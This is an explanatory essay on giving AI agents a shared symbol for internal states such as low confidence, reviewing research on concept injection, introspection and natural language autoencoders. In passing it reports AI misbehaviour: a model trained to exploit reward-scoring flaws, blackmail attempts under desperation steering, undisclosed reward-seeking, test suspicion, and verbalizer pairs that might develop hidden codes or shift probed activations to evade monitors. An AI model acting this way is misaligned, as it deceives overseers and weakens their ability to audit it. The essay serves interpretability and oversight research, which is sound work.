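They tested seven models on 121 concepts that were not in the training set. The best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported an injection in 95.5% of steered trials, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2%. No model reported an injection when there was none. Detection rates varied widely, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

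The model's reports also mostly matched its activations when the text suggested a different concept. When the researchers injected one concept into Gemma 2 9B while the prompt asked about another, the model named the injected one 89% of the time. This fell to 70% when earlier text had primed a different concept. These results are encouraging for ZUV, which must not depend on A rereading its own hesitant wording.

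Training had serious side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. With no vector injected, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. Reducing the extra weights to 90% strength raised Gemma's mathematics score to 33.2% without reducing detection, but the remaining loss still outweighs the benefit for an agent whose main job is looking up dates.

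### Access or reflex

Such training might have given the model access to something inside it, or only taught it a new response to the researchers' vectors. The best evidence for access comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which researchers trained Gemma 3 27B on a similar task by training only one added vector, which stayed the same whatever concept they injected. On 100 new concepts, this vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming by about 55, with no false alarms. A fixed vector can't contain the information that "bread" is present in one trial and absent in the next, so the model must already have been able to register the difference. The researchers think training mainly made the model report more assertively. Fonseca Rivera and Africa likewise found that their model already transformed injected vectors in much the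 same way before training, and that training redirected the result towards a report.

However, their detector responded mainly to vectors similar to those used in training. The researchers made vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and gave them all the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected 96% of those that pointed nearly the same way as the training vectors, but only 1% of those from a method that produced quite different directions. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. When the researchers steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers, all five gave those answers more often than the original models did, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

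Training probably attached a new reflex to information that was already there. ZUV can still belong to a state language if it is a reflex, as long as low confidence triggers it. Dick, in Sellars's story, learned to report his thoughts in much the same way.

Testing on new concepts helps with this by ruling out a memorised list of vectors and replies, but it helps less than the figures suggest. The researchers made all 121 new concepts by the same subtraction and inserted them at the same point, so only their content was new. Naming a concept correctly is also easier than it looks, because adding a "bread" direction late in the model makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. The vectors also had to be fairly strong. Gemma 2 9B detected none at strength 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. A's ordinary doubts may be weaker than anything in the training set.

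A developer should therefore hold out more than individual answers:

- **A subject.** Train on dates and places, then test on people's names and computer code.
- **A cause of doubt.** Train on obscure facts, then test on two bridges with the same name or a source that is hard to read.
- **An origin.** If some of the training cases involve injected low confidence, keep a large test set in which it arose by itself.

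Success on all three would suggest that ZUV depends on something these cases share, and low confidence is the obvious candidate. Failure on the second could mean that A has several conditions that English calls being unsure.

### A way of teaching ZUV

The two methods could be combined as follows, though none of the studies described here tested the combination.

1. Add ZUV as a single token with its own embedding and output row, both copied from a neutral word such as "thing".
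2. Collect A's answers and sort them only by the probe that the dictionary names. Include wrong answers given with high confidence, right answers given with low confidence, obscure bridges that A is sure about, and doubtful answers with no hedging in the text.
3. Turn them into pairs. After a low-confidence answer, the chosen continuation is ZUV and the rejected one is to end the message. After a high-confidence answer, swap them. ZUV should come after the line break, because the probe reads the line break and would otherwise be reading an activation that ZUV had already influenced.
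4. Train the new rows alone. If A still can't use the word, add a small set of extra weights, mix in plenty of ordinary tasks, and recheck A's other abilities and its refusals.
5. Inject the low-confidence vector into some high-confidence cases, below the layer that the probe reads, and train A to emit ZUV there. Inject unrelated concepts and noise into others, and train A not to. Without these, ZUV could come to mean that somebody has tampered with the activations.
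6. Train the embedding on what should follow ZUV, since A will reread its own message as it continues to work.

The pairs in step 3 may matter more than they seem to. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained copies of an open model, OLMo, on ordinary chat answers and then asked them about injected concepts. Copies trained on both chosen and rejected answers reported an injection 14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Copies trained on the chosen answers alone had more false alarms than detections. But the paper's added vector worked well with plain examples of correct reports, so pairs may not be essential when the examples include plenty of cases with nothing to report.

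The developer can then use a version of plug-in evaluation to check for shortcuts. The developer asks A what ZUV means, gives the description to a copy of A that wasn't trained on ZUV, and tells the copy to mark any answer that fits. The developer also tries rival descriptions, such as "answers about obscure dates". If the copy uses that description and marks nearly the same answers that A marks with ZUV, A has probably learned the shortcut, and the training set needs more obscure dates that A is sure about.

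## Giving a second agent the same language

Agent A can now emit ZUV when its confidence is low, but agent B still has to learn what ZUV means. A developer could give B the dictionary entry and some examples, or train the two agents together and let B work out the meaning from the results of its own actions. Researchers have studied joint training for years, first with small networks that started without any language and more recently with language models that pass messages in English.

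### Codes that networks developed themselves

The early experiments turned Lewis's signalling games into training tasks. In one common version, a sender network sees two pictures, one of which is the target, and sends a single symbol that has no meaning at the start. A receiver network sees the same pictures and the symbol, and has to pick the target. Both networks score if the receiver picks correctly.

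Most neural network training relies on small adjustments, which are hard to apply here because a network either sends a symbol or doesn't. One method, REINFORCE, makes the network more likely to repeat choices that scored well. Another, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the choice with a smooth approximation during training. *ReferentialGym* (2020), which classifies games of this kind, notes that fairly simple image-processing networks can develop a working one-symbol code from scratch.

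A symbol that the networks use mostly for pictures of dogs may not mean "dog". *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) compared how the two agents represented the pictures internally. The sender's and receiver's representations matched each other almost perfectly, but they didn't capture what kinds of objects the pictures showed. The agents even communicated successfully about pictures of random noise, which contain no objects. A and B could likewise agree on a symbol for some property of A's activations that often accompanies low confidence, and anyone reading the log would think the symbol meant doubt.

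Later work separated the ways a code can fail. *Emergent Communication* (2022) studied games in which the receiver has to reconstruct what the sender saw, and showed that the training loss splits into two parts. If *X* is the sender's state, *M* is the message, *s* gives the real probability of each state after a message and *r* gives the receiver's estimate, then

loss = H(*X* | *M*) + E[KL(*s*(*X* | *M*) ‖ *r*(*X* | *M*))]

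The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal receiver. The second is the loss added by the actual receiver's misreading. Suppose A's confidence is low in 20% of cases. If A emits ZUV at random, the first part is 0.72 bits, and training B cannot reduce it. If A emits ZUV exactly when its confidence is low, but B takes it to mean a 50% chance of low confidence, the first part is zero and the second averages 0.2 bits, which training B can reduce.

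The choice of game also affects what the symbols mean. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) compared reconstruction with discrimination, in which the receiver picks the right input from several candidates. It found that a code can be optimal for discrimination without giving similar inputs the same message. Suppose A has two symbols for four equally common states: slight doubt, serious doubt, slight desperation and serious desperation. B must choose between A's real state and another picked at random. If each symbol covers two states, B succeeds five times in six, even if one symbol covers slight doubt and serious desperation. Reconstruction gives the agents a reason to use one symbol for both kinds of doubt, because B's guess will then be closer to A's real state.

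### A sender and receiver that use English

The existing system closest to a shared language for states describes a model's activations in English, then reconstructs them from the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it at Anthropic from two adapted copies of the model under study, and present it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short descriptive passages. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. It has the model's layers only up to the one *h* came from, plus a learned final step that converts its own activation into the estimate.

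Training minimises

*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the same squared error that Zhou and colleagues used when they argued that language loses information between agents. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

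The two copies need preparation before they can start this game, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model was "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

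The main training needed no more guesses from Claude. For the open models, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

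Unlike in "1932 ZUV", A doesn't write the message. The verbalizer may describe something A couldn't report, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't show that A can express its state. The reconstructor also isn't an agent with a task of its own.

In a separate test, though, an agent did act on the descriptions. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent, another Claude model, had to discover why Haiku behaved oddly. With the verbalizer's descriptions, the auditor could find the cause without access to the training data. English has an advantage over ZUV here, since the auditor needed no training in a new language. However, descriptions from a later layer named particular biases and never mentioned the scoring software,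 so a receiver can miss something important if the verbalizer reads the wrong layer.

### Changing the message and watching the model

A developer who suspects that a description has nothing to do with the model's behaviour can edit the description and see what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ. They then added it to the original activation at the line break:

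*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a remark about its own humour. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, using a verbalizer trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

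A second experiment is more informative, because adding a "mouse" direction might just make the word "mouse" more likely. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. The edit didn't name any number the model should give, but the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. However, the model's behaviour here depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

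Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice of number. They point out that the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and that all three would respond to the edit in the same way. The dictionary entry for ZUV avoids this problem by naming a measurement instead of a belief.

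### Looking for a private code

A sender and receiver that train together might hide information in the wording. For example, the verbalizer could mention vegetables whenever the model is confident, and the reconstructor would learn to use this, while people would see only a strange remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by reordering the points in each description, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Cutting descriptions to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered it substantially, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

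In early runs without a warm start, however, some of the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept improving. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code even with the warm start.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one of the pairs that Anthropic released, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. An outside model reworded descriptions of 60 conversations without changing their meaning. Denamganaï measured how far this moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the distance to the description of a different conversation. The typical rewording moved it by 2.1%, whereas shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%. The reconstructor therefore depends on word order but hardly at all on the verbalizer's choice of words, as we would expect if it reads ordinary English. However, one rewording in 20 moved it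 by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The outside model also belonged to the same family as the pair, so they may share some tendencies.

The equivalent check for ZUV is to replace it in A's messages with its published definition, "my confidence in this answer is below 50%". If this changes how often B searches again, B has learned something about ZUV that isn't in the dictionary. Freezing A while B learns would prevent the two from changing the code together.

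### How much of the English is true

A description in plain English with no hidden code can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model pick out the descriptions' claims about the text Opus 4.6 had been reading and check them. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those that named specific people or things, and 24% of those about finer details. Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

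*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the released pairs for open models and found that they did worse. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text. An unsupported claim could still be true of the model, for instance if it describes a plan for the next line, but many were invented. For a passage giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

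The same descriptions carried enough information for a model that saw nothing else to pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained pairs themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. This differs from the flat rate at Anthropic, perhaps because the models and the ways of judging claims differed.

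Another experiment, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much depends on the warm start. The researchers trained one pair for Qwen2.5-7B normally and started a second from false statements about each text, which Claude wrote instead of its best guesses. After the warm start, the second pair reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal pair. By the end of reinforcement learning, the second pair had reached 0.68 and the normal pair 0.70, even though 99.3% of the second pair's claims were still implausible as descriptions of the text.

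The successful messages may have contained just enough truth to work. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up, and a pair trained only on the part of the description about the last word reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern. If a verbalizer always calls recipes "dog stories", the reconstructor can learn to rebuild an activation about recipes whenever it reads about dogs.

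Training did remove content the reconstructor couldn't use. When the researchers had the verbalizer end every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, because it took up space and never varied. The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard setup, so the result might not carry over to larger models. But it does show that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still have a high FVE.

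### Why a message can work without being true

The problem is general. In the signalling game for ZUV, the honest code and its opposite scored equally well, and the same holds for any reshuffling π of the messages. If *s* is A's rule for turning a state *x* into a message, *r* is B's rule for turning it back, and B undoes the reshuffling that A applies, then

*r*(π⁻¹(π(*s*(*x*)))) = *r*(*s*(*x*))

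B recovers the same state, but the messages may now be false according to the dictionary. Something outside the game has to set their meaning. In natural language autoencoders, that is mostly the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it.

Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that a description can score well even if part of it is false. For example, a description might tie a model's state to apologetic words such as "sorry", then add that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second half could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. They compare this to calling Texas "the Lone Star State" when explaining how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The phrase identifies Texas but doesn't explain its role in the answer.

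Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that deleting individual true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, so true claims may help because they are usually close to the subject. The deletions also covered only claims about the text. No one has tested whether true claims about what the model is doing, the kind a state language needs, help reconstruction more than false ones.

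Denamganaï measured the gap between finding a state and describing it correctly by running descriptions through the reconstructor and comparing the results with the real activation. The right description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When an outside model altered a single claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave a closer match only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the uncertainty ranged from 47% to 73%, which includes chance. Altering a claim typically increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while using another conversation's description increased it by about 24 degrees.

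This test should have been easy, because the comparison used the real activation, which a human reader wouldn't have. But Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, and Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the pair Anthropic released for the same model were unsupported or contradicted, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. The firmer finding is that changing one claim barely changes the reconstruction.

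That is a serious problem for ZUV, because "1932" and "1932 ZUV" also differ by one symbol. Suppose confidence accounts for 1% of the variation in A's activations. A pair trained to rebuild the whole activation could ignore confidence and lose only 0.01 of its FVE, and it would do better to convey the topic.

Lek and colleagues identify another gap in the reward. When activations and estimates all have length 1, the lowest possible average squared error after a given description is

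2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the description. Imagine four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them, but left and right average to zero, so the error is 2, just as it would be with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the description to remove the noise. Now "horizontal" helps, because the noisy copy suggests which horizontal direction is right. In tests on three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims. It still rewards a description for being useful rather than true.

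A developer teaching B should therefore score it on how well it identifies the state ZUV names, not on how well it rebuilds A's activation. The training cases should come in pairs with the same question and answer but different levels of confidence, so that B can succeed only by reading the symbol.

### Checking for an unspoken suspicion

Some of the most useful descriptions concern Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to raise or lower it and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any token mentioned a test. They automated the marking of which descriptions did so, and it agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time on 186 descriptions they also marked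 by hand.

They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from people using Claude for programming at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its own text.

Next, they steered the model towards or against the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards it raised the share of flagged transcripts and steering against it lowered the share. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Across 11 evaluations, the flagged share fell or stayed the same, although several changes were small enough to be noise.

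These results make it likely that the descriptions respond to something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or exam formatting would also pass all three checks. The objection is fair, so this proposal's list of first states calls the condition "suspicion that the task is artificial". The method also doesn't measure how strong the suspicion is. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant part.

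### When A and B are different models

Everything so far used one model or copies of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalizer also seems to work on other versions of the same model, though they didn't study this closely. Two unrelated models may store the same information in different directions, and even in lists of different lengths.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected several small open models through one shared activation space. Each model *m* has an encoder *E*, which maps its activations into the shared space, and a decoder *D*, which maps them back. An activation from model A becomes one for model B by

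*h*_A→B = *D*_B(*E*_A(*h*_A))

The adapters were trained on four models' activations for the same passages. Each activation had to be recoverable after being mapped into the shared space, and different models' activations for the same passage had to end up close together there. A fifth model, OLMo, was then added by training only its own adapter pair, with everything else frozen. This needed no labels, and 10,000 matching positions in the text worked nearly as well as 100,000.

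Matching an activation from one model to another model's activation for the same passage succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on ordinary text, and 61% to 79% of the time on a harder set with many similar passages. One set of probes, trained on the four original models together, ranked a positive example above a negative one 96.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.3% for probes trained separately for each model. The shared probes scored 95.9% on OLMo without adjustment. On the original models, they did worst at telling angry text from joyful text, at 81% to 89%, but the separate probes did no better.

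So a developer might not have to build a new confidence probe for every agent. But the probes in this study recognised properties of text, such as its topic or emotional tone, and none measured a model's confidence in its own answer. The researchers also chose models that already looked compatible. In their screening, models matched passages either at least 90% of the time or no more than 5%, so the method may not work at all for some pairs of agents.

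Kim and colleagues also sent other models' activations to the verbalizer that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier trained to sort descriptions of Qwen's own activations into nine categories was right 95.3% of the time on those descriptions, 88.2% to 94.4% on descriptions of the four original models' activations, and 84.9% on descriptions of OLMo's. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, with similarity scores of 0.820 to 0.848, compared with 0.866 for Qwen's own activations, where 1 is a perfect match to the target.

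Details can change when a feature is mapped from one model to another. In another experiment, a researcher mapped 45 features from Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma-3-27B and had Gemma's verbalizer describe them. The descriptions were usually recognisable, but a feature for food preparation became one for preparing mushrooms. In the same way, a symbol for serious doubt could become one for doubt about dates, and B's developer wouldn't notice without the original to compare it with.

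A stricter test would pair one model's verbalizer with another model's reconstructor, so that only English passed between them. Kim and colleagues used Qwen's matched pair throughout, so they didn't test this. A developer could do so by giving A and B the same text, passing the description of A's activation from A's verbalizer to B's reconstructor, and comparing the result with B's own activation. Denamganaï's rewording test is mildly encouraging, because a reconstructor that handles another writer's English well might also handle another verbalizer's. But a good match wouldn't show that the description was true.

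### Whether agents that share activations need symbols

ZUV may seem unnecessary if A can send B its activation, which contains far more information and doesn't require anyone to have named the state. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model can use another's activations directly. They translated the activations, inserted them halfway up a second model, and let its upper layers choose the next token. That token matched the one the second model would have chosen by itself 72% to 88% of the time.

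They gave a Llama model a sentence about which AI model it was and passed its activation to Qwen's upper layers, which completed the sentence with "I am Qwen". The receiving model treated the activation as its own state. If A sends B an activation that contains low confidence, B may become unsure without learning that A was. An activation that contains desperation is a more serious risk, because adding a desperation vector made Claude more likely to attempt blackmail. Both risks are inferences from steering experiments, and nobody in this study tested such a transfer. A can instead send "1932 ZUV", which describes A's state without putting B into it.

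A developer could avoid this by having B run a probe on A's activation instead of inserting the activation into B's own layers. The probe would return "low confidence", which is again a symbol, but B would produce it and so would no longer have to rely on A to emit ZUV correctly. This requires access that companies are unlikely to give each other, since an activation may reveal private details of A's conversation.

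Activations are also hard for people to audit. A single OLMo activation has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at the usual precision. A verbalizer needs around 500 tokens to describe it, and the description often includes false details. ZUV, by contrast, takes one token and has one published meaning.

So direct sharing makes most sense between agents that one developer controls, when B needs details that no symbol covers, such as which of two bridges A had in mind. Even then, A should also send ZUV, so that B knows when to look at the activation and an auditor can compare the two.

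## Testing whether a report depends on the state it names

Suppose A has completed its training on ZUV and returns "1932 ZUV". The developer can test this report by changing the state inside A, keeping the text exactly the same, and seeing whether the report changes. This is a better test than asking A whether it really has low confidence in the date. A would probably give a sensible reply, but it could have picked up that reply from human writing, and further questions would have the same problem.

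This is the idea behind concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. He set four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. That dependence runs inside the model. If A works out that it is unsure by rereading its own hesitant sentences, it fails this condition.
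4. The model registers something about the state before reporting it, instead of turning the state straight into words.

Suppose researchers stimulate whatever makes a model more likely to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and finish with "love" only because that is now the most likely word. This report would fail the fourth condition, which Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated directly. ZUV doesn't need to meet this condition, because a reflex is enough for a state language.

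### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey made a vector *v* for a concept such as bread in the usual way, by taking the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for the same request about other words.

He then started a new conversation and told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He added α*v* to the activations at one layer, from the line break before the question to the end of the reply. A layer about two thirds of the way up worked best, with α at 2 or 4. In control trials he added nothing.

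Another Claude model graded the replies. A successful reply had to make sense, say that there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that a thought had been injected.

On 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. They were the most capable models in the study, although capability didn't predict success well among the others. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Opus 4 and 4.1 date from 2025, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence about the newest models.

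Most failures were plain denials. Sometimes the injected concept influenced the denial, as when a model with "ocean" injected wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could overwhelm the model. For example, a model with "dust" injected claimed to see a speck of it. Successful replies also included details that nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense". A symbol with one defined meaning has the advantage of leaving no room for such embellishments.

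The model also did much worse when the prompt didn't mention injections. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42% of injected trials and 20% of normal ones, but only 2 of 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept. In ordinary work, A will have to emit ZUV without being asked about its confidence, so testing A by asking first may overestimate how well it does.

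### Disowned words and deliberate thoughts

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said it was an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant to write it, so its answer depended on its earlier activations and not only on whether the word fit the text. A developer could adapt this test by inserting ZUV after answers that A gave with high confidence. If A called those symbols accidental but said it had meant the ones it produced itself, that would be some evidence that it checks ZUV against its earlier state.

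He also tested whether models can control their activations. He told them to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or while trying not to think about it. The pattern for "aquariums" was stronger when models were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to, but it was above its usual level in both cases. This held for every model in the study. So when an auditor compares ZUV with a probe, the agent might be able to shift the pattern that the probe measures.

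Lindsey injected a concept into models while they read an unrelated sentence, and the models could often both repeat the sentence and name the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends this to six models that accept images. Each model has to name the main object in a picture, say whether a concept was injected, and name that concept. This distinguishes a model that reports an injected airplane concept from one that claims to see an airplane in the picture. ZUV needs a similar test of whose doubt it expresses, in which A is confident but reads about a character who is in doubt.

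### Information that doesn't reach the answer

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) used a stricter version of the test on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. The researchers injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The model could not infer the injection from its own output or respond to an ongoing disturbance, so any effect had to come through the stored results.

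With a plain question, injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also gave the model a list of nine concepts and measured how much its choice revealed about the injected one. Mutual information expresses this in bits:

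*I* = log₂ 9 − H(injected concept | model's choice)

The first term is 3.17 bits, the uncertainty about nine equally likely concepts, and the second is the uncertainty left once we know the choice. The researchers recovered 0.61 bits with the plain question, which is like cutting the list from nine concepts to about six. With the document they recovered 1.05 bits, which is like cutting it to between four and five. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt the researchers could recover "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

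Much of this information never reached the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final word-scoring step to its earlier layers and found that the signal for "yes" peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. If the signal for confidence drops in the same way, training ZUV's output row alone won't be enough.

The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "salient" gave 68% accuracy with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, where guessing would give 50%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. So if one way of asking A about its confidence yields nothing useful, a developer shouldn't conclude that A can't report it.

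*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* explains part of the suppression in Gemma 3 27B. A group of features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, pushes the model towards answering "no" by default. An injected vector activates many features just after the layer where it enters, each sensitive to certain directions, and together these reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The version of the model before chat training had no substantial mechanism of this kind and answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection.

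The researchers suspected that training a model to refuse harmful requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in activation space that drives refusals, the model's detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. It detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False alarms rose from none to 7.3%, and they matter more when the state is rare. If ZUV had these rates and A's confidence were low in 20% of cases, about three in ten ZUVs would be false. Removing the direction would also weaken A's refusals, so training A to report is the better option.

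### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Detecting an injection and naming its content seem to be different abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept.

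When Qwen and Llama named a wrong concept, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the concept's content, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

Two further experiments support the separation between detecting an injection and identifying its concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injections were in the later half of the model. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while right ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. They conclude that the model first detects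 that something is off, and that the continuing injection then sometimes causes it to produce the right word.

*Introspection or entropy?* reached a similar result with a simpler test on 14 open models. It injected one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked whether the model detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept.

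This seems to conflict with the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who recovered information about which concept it was. But most of their evidence comes from layers below the output, and they accept that a concept can leave traces there without the model recognising it. In their Qwen model, the prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, but they found no such relationship in two larger models.

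This suggests that agents using a state language may be able to say "something is unusual" well before they can say "I suspect a test" or "desperation is affecting this response". A developer could give the general message its own symbol. But if several specific symbols all respond to the same general alarm, A might emit the symbol for a suspected test whenever anything disturbed its processing, and B would discount good work for no reason.

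ZUV may report A's doubt better than these results imply. Doubt about a date is routine for A, so a general alarm for unusual states may not respond to it. But the path that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced in Gemma from confidence to a verbal rating was specific to confidence, and it carried a state that the model itself had produced. The findings about "apple" concern vectors added from outside the model, so they may not apply to every state.

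### Other reasons for a "yes"

Injection might raise the chance of "yes" without the model detecting anything. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that injection brings the scores of "yes" and "no" closer together on any question. It made "yes" more likely for "Is the Earth flat?" and often less likely for "Is the Earth round?" On average across the 14 models, injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts no further towards "yes" than answers to unrelated factual questions, but individual models differed greatly in both directions.

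Lindsey had checked whether injection biased Opus 4.1 toward "yes" by asking it unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and injection didn't produce more "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss such a bias. Suppose the score for "yes" starts 10 points below the score for "no" and injection raises it by 2. The probability of "yes" goes from 0.005% to 0.03%, a change too small to notice by counting answers. If the score starts only 1 point below, the same increase takes the probability from 27% to 73%.

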